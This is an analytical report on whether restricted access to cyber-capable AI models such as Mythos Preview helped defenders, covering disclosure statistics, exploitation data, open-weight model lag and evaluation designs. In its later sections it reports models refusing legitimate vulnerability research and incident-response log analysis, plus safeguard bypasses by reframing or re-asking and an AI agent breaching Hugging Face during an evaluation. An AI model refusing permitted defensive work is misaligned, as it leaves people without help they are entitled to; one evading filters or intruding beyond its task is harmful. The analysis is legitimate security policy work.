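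The third row of the table deals with the public models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, two months before the Glasswing launch, and the Chinese firms could not use it. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February onwards, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell from 0.784 to 0.486, which corresponds to an effect of about 63%, and the February change came to about 57%. This split may understate the effect of Mythos Preview, since the February change also covers March, when partners were already trying the restricted model. Still, much of the headline figure seems to reflect a change that began with a model anyone outside the barred countries could buy.

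### The rise outside Glasswing

Adding up Mosk's counts for individual firms shows what happened after the comparison with the 26 had to stop:

| Flaws published per month | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Glasswing firms | 343 | 675 | 1,899 |
| 267 Chinese firms | 169 | 204 | 187 |
| Oracle | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| The other 25 large non-Chinese firms | 168 | 169 | 266 |

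In April and May, disclosures nearly doubled at the partners and stayed flat at the 25 firms, which is consistent with access helping. Then Oracle, which was not a launch partner, increased its disclosures about 26-fold. None of the biggest partners came close; Google's count, for example, grew less than tenfold.

Mosk does not establish whether Oracle obtained Mythos Preview in June or used OpenAI's models or its own tools. If Oracle had no access to Mythos Preview, a very large rise in disclosures was possible without Glasswing. If it had access, the rise is further evidence that restricted models lead to more disclosures, but Oracle no longer belongs in a comparison group.

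The same problem affects the best-known chart of the period. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted around 1,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June from a group of notable organisations, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement. In a later update, Epoch AI (2026) put July's total at around 2,500. It also raised the pre-announcement record from about 440 to 490, because severity ratings change after publication. That revision lowered the June multiple to just over three.

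Epoch's 21 organisations include both Glasswing partners, such as Microsoft and Apple, and non-partners, such as Oracle, Adobe, Intel, SAP and Samsung. Epoch did not separate the two groups, so its chart shows that disclosures rose sharply at large software makers, but not whether access caused the rise. Oracle's release schedule may also have affected the July figure, because the company has traditionally published its fixes in quarterly batches, including one in July.

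Timing is also a problem. Dror Poleg notes that serious disclosures on a dashboard covering twenty large vendors were already rising in February. Some of the rise also extends well beyond the companies with access. According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), forecasters at FIRST, an international association of security teams, found that CVEs from all sources were running 46% above their original forecast. They attributed this to AI-assisted discovery and changes in how people report flaws.

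Unlike Epoch's chart, Mosk's analysis includes month effects, which control for anything that raised disclosures at all firms, including the Chinese ones. However, they cannot control for a change that affected large American companies but not the Chinese ones, such as better public models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Whether the comparison is fair

With only 13 firms in the treated group, one unusual company could produce the result. Mosk left out each partner in turn, and β stayed between 0.691 (without Google) and 0.872 (without the Linux Foundation). He also calculated the uncertainty range in twelve ways, and eleven of the ranges exclude zero. The small number of firms is a reason to distrust the exact figure of 120%, but probably not the direction of the effect.

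Anthropic's choice of partners is harder to correct for. It picked companies with widely used software and, in most cases, large security teams. These companies were likely to expand their use of AI anyway. Microsoft, for example, uses an AI system called MDASH to find flaws to fix in its monthly patches, according to the security company Brinqa. When Mosk let the Glasswing firms follow their own upward trend from January 2024, the estimate fell only to 0.687, still about a doubling. But a steady trend would not capture a company's decision in spring 2026 to search much harder for flaws.

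Along with the model, the partners also got usage credits, and Anthropic's warnings gave security chiefs a good argument for a larger budget. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and, as Epoch AI (2026) notes, added GPT-5.5-Cyber and its own partner programme on 7 May. Mosk therefore measured the combined effect of being a Glasswing company in mid-2026, with the model, the money, the attention and any other tools.

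The Chinese firms also face different disclosure rules. China requires software makers to report a flaw to the government within two days and forbids researchers to publish the details before a fix exists. These rules date from 2021, and difference-in-differences accounts for lasting differences of this kind. A tightening of the rules in April 2026 would bias the comparison, because it would reduce Chinese disclosures for reasons unrelated to AI.

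Mosk looked for signs that the Chinese authorities were holding back flaws and found none. Flaws that Chinese companies published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month, and those published through independent bodies rose from 99 to 123. But he can't rule out that the authorities held back flaws that never entered any public database, which they might well have wanted to do after reading about Mythos Preview.

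Differences in size also distort the comparison, because the study adds 1 to each firm's count of flaws before taking logarithms. Before the launch, the average Chinese firm published 0.6 flaws a month and the average partner published 29. If a firm goes from 1 flaw to 2, log(1 + N) rises by 0.41, but if it goes from 29 to 58, the rise is 0.68. A doubling at every firm would therefore look like an advantage for the large ones.

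This does not seem to have produced the main result. The Poisson method doesn't require adding 1, and it gives a higher estimate. Mosk also restricted the Chinese group to 27 established technology firms, which averaged about five flaws a month, and still found an increase of about 90%.

Mosk is the study's only author. The preprint had been public for about a month by early December, and no peer-reviewed version appears to exist. His checks are unusually thorough for such a new paper, but other economists have had little time to repeat them.

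### Whether the partners fixed flaws more slowly

If the partners found many more flaws with the same number of engineers, fixes should take longer. Mosk tested this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's maker. The programme records the dates of its report and its public advisory, which normally follows the fix.

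The estimate suggests that the partners began fixing these reports faster relative to other companies after they gained access, but it is not statistically significant. It does rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Before access, the partners fixed 28% of these reports within 90 days, compared with 35% at other companies.

Mosk then looked at Linux distributions, the organisations that package open-source programs for users. They had to pass on more fixes for Glasswing software without having the model themselves, but their median time to do so stayed at one day.

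These results are encouraging, but they cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed. A report still waiting for a fix in October would normally have had no advisory, so the slowest cases are missing. If access had caused some reports to stall, this test could have missed it. Mosk's estimate implies roughly 470 additional disclosures a month. He compares this with the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic said Glasswing had found by late May, and concludes that a shortage of engineers may be delaying work on flaws that are not yet public.

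### Where outside researchers went

Many independent researchers earn money by reporting flaws in large companies' products. A company that uses AI to find its own flaws leaves fewer for them to find. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024 and compared them by how much of their work that year was on Glasswing firms' code.

He estimates that, compared with researchers who had not worked on this code, those who had worked only on it reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese companies' code. They were no more likely to stop working, and their total output may have risen. If this is right, restricted access also helps companies outside the programme a little, because experienced researchers give their code more attention.

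The 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code each lost only about one find every two years. Mosk also points out that their finds in this code were already gradually falling during 2025, relative to other researchers'. Some of the loss may be the usual decline after a good year.

The 57% is also easy to misread because it is a relative figure. After the launch, flaws in Glasswing code that involved a finder from 2024 roughly doubled, and those found only by newcomers quadrupled. This suggests that many other people, probably with AI tools of their own, moved into the partners' code, more than that specialists were driven out of it. Competition from the companies' internal teams is therefore a less certain explanation for the specialists' move.

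If researchers moved from Glasswing code to other companies' code and found more flaws there, they raised the counts of the companies without access. The difference between the groups would then understate the effect of access on the partners' own searches.

### A smaller share of flaws exploited, but no fewer attacks

Mosk tested whether attackers exploited fewer of the partners' flaws by dating the earliest known exploitation of each flaw with two catalogues, one from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and a larger one from VulnCheck. The share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, from a starting level of 1.4%.

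Both before and after the launch, the partners published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

An invented example shows how both can be true:

| Case | Flaws published | Flaws exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 400 | 6 | 1.5% |
| After, with no attack prevented | 1,200 | 6 | 0.5% |
| After, with four attacks prevented | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |

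The share falls by two thirds in both of the later cases. In one of them, the company has only disclosed 800 more flaws, which attackers were ignoring, and its customers suffer as many attacks as before. Mosk calls this dilution. He estimated that disclosures rose by 120%, and dilution alone would then cut the share by about 54%. That is most of the fall he found, and well within its margin of error.

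The share of zero-days also falls almost automatically for another reason. Companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody has caught an attacker using it. A model instead finds flaws by reading code, so if it finds many of them, the zero-day share falls even if attackers carry on as before.

The two main results also come from different comparisons. The one-month share fell relative to the Chinese firms. The count, for flaws published up to May, was unchanged relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms. Against those 26 firms, the three-month share fell significantly but the one-month share did not. Mosk needed the second group because people usually notice attacks on Chinese products late. For those products, the first evidence of exploitation appears a median of 175 days after a flaw is published, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing products. In the main study period,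 only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws had known exploitation within three months.

### The same dilution across all software

VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 show a similar pattern well beyond Glasswing. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The number of published CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number of flaws with new evidence of exploitation rose only 10%. The ratio of exploited to published flaws fell to 1.4%, from 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026).

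These totals cover all software, most of it from makers without access to a restricted model, and half of the period came before the Glasswing launch. A falling share is therefore not a sign of access. VulnCheck's figures make dilution a more convincing explanation for Mosk's result, but they do not independently confirm his figures because he uses the same catalogue.

The figures on zero-days are no clearer. In the first half of 2026, attackers had used 23.4% of the newly exploited flaws on or before the day of publication. That share was down from 28.9% in 2025 but close to the 23.6% that VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives for 2024. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 116 such zero-days in six months, compared with 256 in all of 2025, or 128 per half-year.

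However, the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, so owners who patch once a quarter would often be too late.

Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for flaws in general. This suggests that AI-assisted searches find at least some flaws that attackers would exploit. Garrity concludes that giving defenders better models is more likely to help them than to help attackers, but that the evidence so far points to a modest effect and a good deal of hype.

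These results depend on whose count of exploited flaws is used. VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the half-year. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 239 for the same period, and 82 for CISA's list. Mosk repeated his analysis with CISA's catalogue alone and found the same pattern, which is reassuring, though a smaller catalogue makes changes harder to detect.

Attacks may also have increased since. Cyber Daily's *Exploit of high-impact vulnerabilities soared in July* (2026) reports that the security company Recorded Future counted 85 actively exploited flaws that month, up 44% from June. Monthly counts this small vary a lot, so one month's rise is weak evidence of a trend.

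### Finding unused flaws and getting there before attackers

Mosk distinguishes finding latent flaws, which attackers are not using, from pre-emption, which means fixing a flaw that attackers would otherwise have used. His evidence supports the discovery of latent flaws. The additional flaws existed, many were severe, and there is no sign that attackers were exploiting them. In the formula for defensive value, he can count the fixes but cannot estimate p, the chance that attackers would have used the flaws.

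Some indirect signs suggest that p was not negligible. FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days. The partners' flaws scored as high on average after the launch as before it, relative to either comparison group. Researchers also published working exploit code for about the same share of them. But early scores depend heavily on a flaw's type and on whether exploit code exists, so they mostly show that the new flaws looked as dangerous as the old ones.

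If defenders were pre-empting attackers on a large scale, the number of zero-days in the partners' products should eventually fall. It had not fallen among the flaws Mosk could compare, those published up to May. He reasonably argues that it is too early to expect a fall, because attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch. In the abstract, he writes that AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". This is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that attackers would otherwise have exploited those flaws.

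The counts are also too small to exclude a real benefit. Mosk estimates that the number of flaws exploited within three months fell by about a third relative to the 26 firms, with a 95% range from a 68% fall to a 38% rise. He says the data rule out a doubling of attacks. That is true for this count but not for flaws exploited within one month, where the range runs from a 54% fall to a 164% rise.

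The partners have only about four zero-days a month, or 24 in half a year. If access prevented a quarter of them, the total would drop to 18, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

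## What restricting access does to the benefit

Mosk measured what access did for the companies that had it. Restriction also affects everyone else. It may delay attackers' access to an equally good model, but it leaves most defenders without one in the meantime.

The obvious alternative is to give the same model to everyone on the same day, without filters. Attackers would then have it while nearly all the flaws it can find were still open. Under restriction, approved defenders get some months to close flaws first, while the excluded ones make do with weaker tools. A simple account of the difference is:

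Net effect of restriction = v × r × (T − d) − c × T

- r is the number of flaws that approved defenders find each month.
- T is the head start in months, until attackers have a similar model.
- d is the number of months from finding a flaw to installing its fix.
- v is the harm attackers would have done with an average one of these flaws if everyone had got the model at once.
- c is the harm per month that excluded defenders would have prevented with the model.

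If d is longer than T, no fix arrives in time and the gain is zero.

Suppose approved defenders have an eight-month head start and find 100 flaws a month, and each flaw fixed before the head start ends prevents $10,000 in harm. If a fix takes five months to reach users, approved defenders fix 300 flaws in time and prevent $3 million in harm. If excluded defenders lose $200,000 a month, or $1.6 million in all, restriction has a net benefit of $1.4 million. But if a fix takes seven months, approved defenders fix only 100 flaws in time, and restriction has a net cost of $600,000.

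All of those numbers are invented. The real ones are mostly missing:

| Term | Public evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| T, the head start | Tests of open-weight models | When attackers get an unfiltered model as good as Mythos Preview |
| r, flaws found | Company totals and Anthropic's ledger | How many are distinct and serious |
| d, time to an installed fix | Patch dates for some flaws | When users install the patches |
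| v, harm per flaw | Records of attacks that happened | Which of the repaired flaws attackers would have used |
| c, loss to excluded defenders | Complaints and single cases | Almost everything |

Researchers have put most of their effort into T.

### How long attackers have to wait

An attacker without Mythos Preview can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated network attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore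 estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

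AISI compared the Chinese models with closed models from before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and said its results could not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. Adding four to seven months to 7 April therefore does not show that attackers caught up with Mythos Preview between August and November.

A later test suggests that they had not yet done so. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder, it beat GLM-5.2 and helped to develop exploits without refusing. It also completed a simulated network attack, though TechInformed notes that this network, too, had no defenders. On ExploitBench, the test of building exploits for part of Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against an average of 76% for the leading US models. It failed to run code of its own choosing in any of the 41 tasks,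 while the US models succeeded in 20 on average.

The measured lag therefore depends heavily on which closed model is used for comparison. Kimi K3's 32% is close to the 34% that GPT-5.5, only about three months older, scored in Anthropic's runs, but Mythos Preview scored 69% in the same runs. These comparisons are rough because the conditions differed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. GLM-5.3 was out by mid-August, so this would still be the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

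CAISI ran the US models with their safeguards switched off, so the gap it measured is between what a criminal can download and what an approved defender can use. A criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and the filtered public version of a US model might well prefer Kimi K3.

Anthropic's forecast of the lag is longer than AISI's figure. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. One rival model, GPT-5.5, was already close when OpenAI released it 16 days after the Mythos announcement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. But OpenAI put filters on the public version of GPT-5.5, so its release did not by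 itself end defenders' head start.

The delay also depends on the restrictions keeping outsiders out. Outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a vendor. If they were only curious, that changes little, but a criminal with the same access would face no delay, however far behind the open-weight models are. Each new member brings its own staff and suppliers, so wider access probably makes leaks more likely.

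Restricting customers' access also does not limit the developer's own use of a model. The July intrusion at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's models during an internal evaluation, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed some days later.

### What a head start is worth

The head start helps mainly when flaws are fixed on users' machines before attackers can find them. If nobody fixes anything during that time, attackers do the same damage a few months later, which is a small benefit for a large programme.

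By November, nearly nine in ten of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers still had no recorded patch, so the head start had not visibly protected users from those flaws. Glasswing's partners fix their own products, but they had also released far fewer patches than the number of flaws they had found.

In the formula, shortening the patching delay d by a month closes as many extra flaws as lengthening the head start T by a month. Shortening d is better, because a longer head start also means another month of losses for excluded defenders. A developer that wants more benefit from restriction should therefore fund faster patching before trying to keep the model closed for longer.

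There is a limit to how far d can fall. Cloudflare spoke to more than one security team that was trying to get a patch into production within two hours of a CVE's publication. If testing that a patch breaks nothing else takes a day, such a team has to skip the test, and Cloudflare warns that the resulting bugs tend to be worse than the original ones. When Cloudflare let the model write patches itself, a few fixed the flaw but quietly broke something that other code depended on.

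Cloudflare would rather companies make flaws harder to reach. A company can put a filter in front of a program, or separate its systems so that an intruder in one cannot get into the next. This protects against flaws nobody has found yet, so it stays useful after the head start ends. Cloudflare sells this kind of protection, but the advice is old and sound, and a company can follow much of it without a restricted model.

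### Who goes without

When it expanded Glasswing in June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The programme then had about 200 members, at most 0.1% of that number.

This overstates the exclusion, because many of the new members supply software to others. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small clinic outside Glasswing still benefits when the maker of its operating system fixes a flaw. But it gets no such help with its own booking software or a badly configured server, because no member is looking at them.

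Small firms have the fewest ways to get direct access to restricted models. Mythos 5 has been available in Claude Security since August, but only to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Others can wait for security vendors to build the model into their products. In May, R&D World listed the partners in Palo Alto Networks' Frontier AI Alliance, including Accenture, Deloitte, IBM and McKinsey. All the listed partners were consulting or IT services companies, so a research laboratory would presumably have had to hire one of them.

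Open-source maintainers often receive the model's findings without being able to run it. Stenberg's curl is the best-documented example. A maintainer who could run the model might test a finding, ask for a different patch, or check whether a fix had worked. But many maintainers already lack the time to read reports, so access alone would not help them much. In August, Anthropic created a fund with $35 million in Claude credits for people who patch open-source software, automate the work, or redesign projects to resist whole classes of attack. The credits can help maintainers write patches faster, but they don't pay for maintainers' working hours.

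Operators of power, water and other industrial systems were largely missing from Glasswing until June. Many of them patch quarterly or less often, so the first effect of access might be a longer list of known problems. A model could still help them sooner by finding problems they can often fix without waiting for a supplier, such as unnecessary internet connections.

Organisations outside the United States depend on both Anthropic and the US government for access. The June expansion left out most of the world, including every company under Chinese control. A foreign hospital that gets access can lose it because of a US government decision, as foreign members of Glasswing did ten days after the expansion.

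The resulting harm is much less clear. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, told R&D World that organisations already building AI defences will be far better prepared than slower ones when attackers get the next generation of tools. His prediction is plausible, but he gave no figures.

Mosk's comparison of the launch partners with other large companies comes closest to a measurement. If access explains why the partners' disclosures rose faster in April and May, the other companies missed out on some discoveries. But those companies, such as Intel and Adobe, can afford good alternatives and probably gained a little from bug researchers who moved to their code. A count of published flaws also cannot show whether attackers broke into more of the excluded companies. A fair estimate of c would need attack records for small organisations, many of which never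 notice or report an intrusion.

### When the model refuses

Defenders with access to a model may still not get its help. Glasswing's version of Mythos Preview lacked the extra filters on public models, but it still sometimes refused legitimate work. According to Cloudflare, the model refused to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then agreed to search the same code after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case, it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but would not write a demonstration exploit. Cloudflare's staff got a different answer when they framed the request differently. Even an identical request could succeed on one run and fail on the next.

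Refusals of this kind inconvenience defenders but do little to stop attackers. If a model refused half the time at random, someone who asked five times would get at least one answer 97% of the time. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Cloudflare, which documented the false refusals, concluded that refusals by the model it used were not a complete safeguard, and that any public version would need safeguards beyond those in the version it used.

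Anthropic's filters are more consistent, but they block some harmless work on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that its classifiers have a safety margin, meaning that they also block requests that are probably innocent. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. A wide margin makes it harder to get a dangerous request past the classifier, because a request that narrowly avoids being blocked is usually still harmless. It also means that the model refuses to debug some developers' code. Anthropic does not give the share of blocked requests that were legitimate, which is the number a defender would most want.

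The clearest case from a live incident is the July breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent system broke in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts helped catch the intrusion. The security team then wanted to use AI agents to analyze the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events, and first tried leading models from commercial providers.

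The providers' safeguards blocked the investigation because their filters could not distinguish it from preparing an attack. An investigator has to show the model real attack commands and exploit code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable, though Hugging Face's post does not name them. Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

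The harm from the refusals is hard to judge because Hugging Face does not report how long the failed attempts took or whether the intruder got any further in the meantime. A free model then did the job well, so the incident is better evidence of wasted time than of a disaster. A hospital without powerful computers or anyone who could set up GLM-5.2 might have fared worse. Hugging Face advises defenders to have an open model ready beforehand, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It has a commercial interest in giving this advice because its business depends on people using open models, but the hosted models did refuse to do real log analysis.

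Later that month, the chip maker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, in which more than 40 organisations promised to share open security tools. Platformer traces the alliance to frustration over the refusals but regards it mostly as a lobbying effort. It also says the Trump administration had required Anthropic and OpenAI to limit their models' cyber abilities before release. If so, the companies could not simply have loosened their filters for investigators.

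An access programme should help with this problem. Anthropic's Defense Access tier now covers incident response, and Anthropic promises a decision in two days. That can be too long to wait during an attack, so a company would need to apply before one happens.

### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the country. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement, which Willison (2026) reposted. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American defenders.

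The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner, had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. It reports that many of them, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

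If Anthropic is right, the suspension kept very little from attackers, at least as far as this technique went. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the bypass, although it says CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government may also have been more worried about future bypasses than about this one.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to what the company, quoted by Fortune (2026), called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Only US organisations had it back by 30 June, when the government lifted the controls. Fable 5, the public model, returned on 1 July after a 19-day suspension. It came with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

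Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what defenders lost in those weeks. Anthropic's account gives no count of interrupted scans or delayed patches.

Epoch AI's monthly counts of serious CVEs rose in June and again in July, with no obvious dip. This is only weak evidence that the suspension did no harm, because companies usually publish a flaw some weeks after finding it, and such a steep rise could easily hide a short drop in discoveries.

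Even a careful study of the suspension might find little effect, because the order named only the two new models and Anthropic said access to its others would continue. Partners who had been using Mythos Preview since April could therefore probably go back to it, and few of them could have built much around Mythos 5 in three days. The suspension is better evidence of the risk of depending on a hosted model than of the value of Mythos. An outage of the same length in December, after six months of use and in the middle of an attack, could do much more harm.

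### Narrow and broad programmes

Anthropic began with a small group and OpenAI argued for a large one, but their results are hard to compare because Anthropic has published far more, including outside reviews of its findings and totals for its partners' flaws and patches. OpenAI's most prominent number, its count of approved organisations and workspaces, measures only the size of its programme. OpenAI also claims that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws, but that is its most restricted model, so the figure is little evidence of what most approved users achieved.

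Anthropic's own figures allow a better comparison. In the three weeks after Claude Security launched, its customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using the public Opus 4.7, or about 700 a week. The 33 Glasswing organisations that answered Anthropic's survey released more than 9,300 patches. If they released them between April and July, the period the survey covers for discoveries, that is fewer than 600 a week.

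So a broad product with a public model may have closed flaws about as fast as a narrow programme with a restricted one. The units don't quite match, since one patch can fix several vulnerabilities. Anthropic also does not say how many customers were involved or how serious their flaws were. The patches from Glasswing's partners could easily be worth more if they mostly fixed flaws in software like Windows or Chrome, which matter to far more people than flaws in a single company's internal software. But the figures don't support the idea that a small group with the best model must close more flaws than a large group with a good one.

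In August, Anthropic began combining the two approaches. It reasons that direct access is the most dangerous kind, because a malicious user can steer the model step by step. Someone who uses Mythos 5 through Claude Security or a partner's product receives only a finished result, such as a list of suggested patches, and can't ask for an exploit. If this works, c falls while attackers still have to wait.

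Giving customers only finished reports also removes some of what made the model useful to experts. Cloudflare's engineers got good results by building their own harness around Mythos Preview and adjusting it, which those customers cannot do. Anthropic's August announcement included no results for this kind of access. In Semgrep's test that month, Mythos 5 inside Claude Security missed most of the known permission flaws, so on that task at least, defenders with this form of access got much less than the model's reputation would suggest.

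## How to measure the benefit while access stays closed

The most direct sign that a restricted model protects people would be fewer attacks on the software its users maintain. Anyone can look for that in public records without a developer's permission. But attacks through new flaws are rare, so a drop could take years to detect. Other tests would be faster, and some need only one company willing to take part.

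### Waiting for attacks to fall

Mosk counts about four zero-days a month across the 13 Glasswing firms. Even if nothing changed, chance alone would produce some months with two and others with six. Statisticians describe random counts like these with a Poisson model. Under that model, a simple comparison of equal periods before and after access needs:

Months on each side = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/a + 1/b) ÷ (ln(b/a))²

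Here a is the monthly number of zero-days before access, b is the number after, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of seeing a change that isn't there, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power).

If access halves the number from 4 to 2, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.75 ÷ 0.48, or about 12 months on each side. Confirming a 30% fall, from 4 to 2.8, takes about 37 months on each side, so researchers could expect to do it by about May 2029, counting from the April 2026 launch.

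This assumes that zero-days arrive independently and at a steady rate, that access has its full effect at once, and that nothing else changes. These assumptions are all doubtful. One group of attackers may use several flaws in a single campaign, which makes the counts more variable. If their variance is twice what it would be under a Poisson model, the wait doubles. Attackers had also prepared many of this year's zero-days before the launch. If better AI tools would otherwise have raised the number to six a month, a programme that held it at four would appear to have done nothing.

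A longer record from before the launch makes a change somewhat easier to detect. Mosk's data start in January 2024, 27 months before the launch. If the rate was steady throughout that period, a halving could be detected about ten months after the launch, in early 2027. A 30% fall would still take more than four years to detect.

A comparison group corrects for changes that affect everyone, but its zero-day count also varies by chance. This variation adds 2/c to the bracket in the formula, where c is the group's monthly count. Mosk's 26 large non-Chinese firms had about 1.2 zero-days a month before the launch.

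| Comparison | Months on each side to detect a halving | Months on each side to detect a 30% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after only | 12 | 37 |
| With a comparison group that has 4 zero-days a month | 20 | 68 |
| With a comparison group that has 1.2 a month | 39 | 140 |

The fairer test is also much slower. Mosk should rerun his analysis as new months of data arrive, but the result will come too late for anyone deciding on access in 2027.

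The time between detecting a zero-day attack and patching the vulnerability may change sooner. Mosk cites research that found a median delay of 9 days and an average of 34. Defenders have more control over this delay than over how often attackers strike.

### Running both models on the same code

An evaluator with access to a restricted model could get a useful answer within weeks by running it and the best public model on the same programs, with the same harness and budget. Repeating the runs in a simple harness would complete the two-by-two comparison of models and harnesses.

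To score the results, the evaluator has to know which flaws are in the code. It can plant some, for instance by deleting a line that checks the length of a message. This gives an exact count, though planted flaws may be easier to find than the mistakes programmers make.

Alternatively, it can save copies of real programs, run both models on them now and store the results. A year later, it can check which of the flaws disclosed during that year each model had found. Neither model can have seen those flaws in training. When a flaw is already known, a model may reproduce the answer from its training data, which is partly why Carlini and colleagues turned to unknown flaws.

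Scoring against later disclosures probably favours the public model, though, because many of the people looking for flaws that year will be using public models. A flaw that only the restricted model can find may stay undisclosed and look like a false alarm. Reviewers have to check the findings that match no disclosure by hand, without knowing which model produced them. The set should also include repaired programs, to catch a model that flags everything as vulnerable.

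Suppose the evaluator plants 200 flaws. Both models find 130 of them and both miss 30. The restricted model alone finds another 30, and the public model alone finds 10. Only the last 40 distinguish the models, and if the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen about once in 450 tests. (Several similar flaws in one program would count for less, because a model that finds one will probably find the others.)

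The evaluator should then have each model write patches and ask maintainers whether they would accept them. This would measure how much the restricted model adds to finding and fixing flaws on a given budget, but not whether attackers would have used those flaws.

The developer has to permit the test and its publication. Government evaluators already have the access they need. Mosk reports that in CAISI's exploit-building test, ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8. Comparing the models on patches would mostly require a different task.

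Testing a model on planted flaws reveals almost nothing to attackers. Testing it on real programs is riskier because the evaluator ends up with previously unknown flaws that it has to report and keep secret.

Companies have tried parts of this design. XBOW tested a restricted model and a public one in the same harness, but scored them on exploits. In April, Carlini and colleagues gave several models one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275. The difference on the same code is large, but getting from a crash to a repaired flaw takes more work.

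### Drawing lots

A test on selected code can't show whether a busy hospital would get anything fixed. To find out, a developer could choose at random among eligible applicants. If 400 organisations qualify for 200 places, the developer draws lots. The winners get the restricted model now. The others get the best public model with the same training and credits, then the restricted model six months later. Both groups report the flaws they fix, how long the fixes take to install, and any break-ins.

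Because chance decides who gets access, the groups should have similar staff, budgets and enthusiasm. Mosk could not guarantee this for Anthropic's hand-picked partners. The analysis has to keep every organisation in its assigned group, including those that win access but never use the model. Otherwise, the model would look better than it is because the organisations that use it are the ones with time to do so.

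Even this trial would probably be too small to measure an effect on break-ins. If one organisation in a hundred suffers a serious break-in each month, then by the formula above, detecting a halving would take about 400 organisations in each group for a year. Installed fixes are a more realistic outcome to measure in the first trial.

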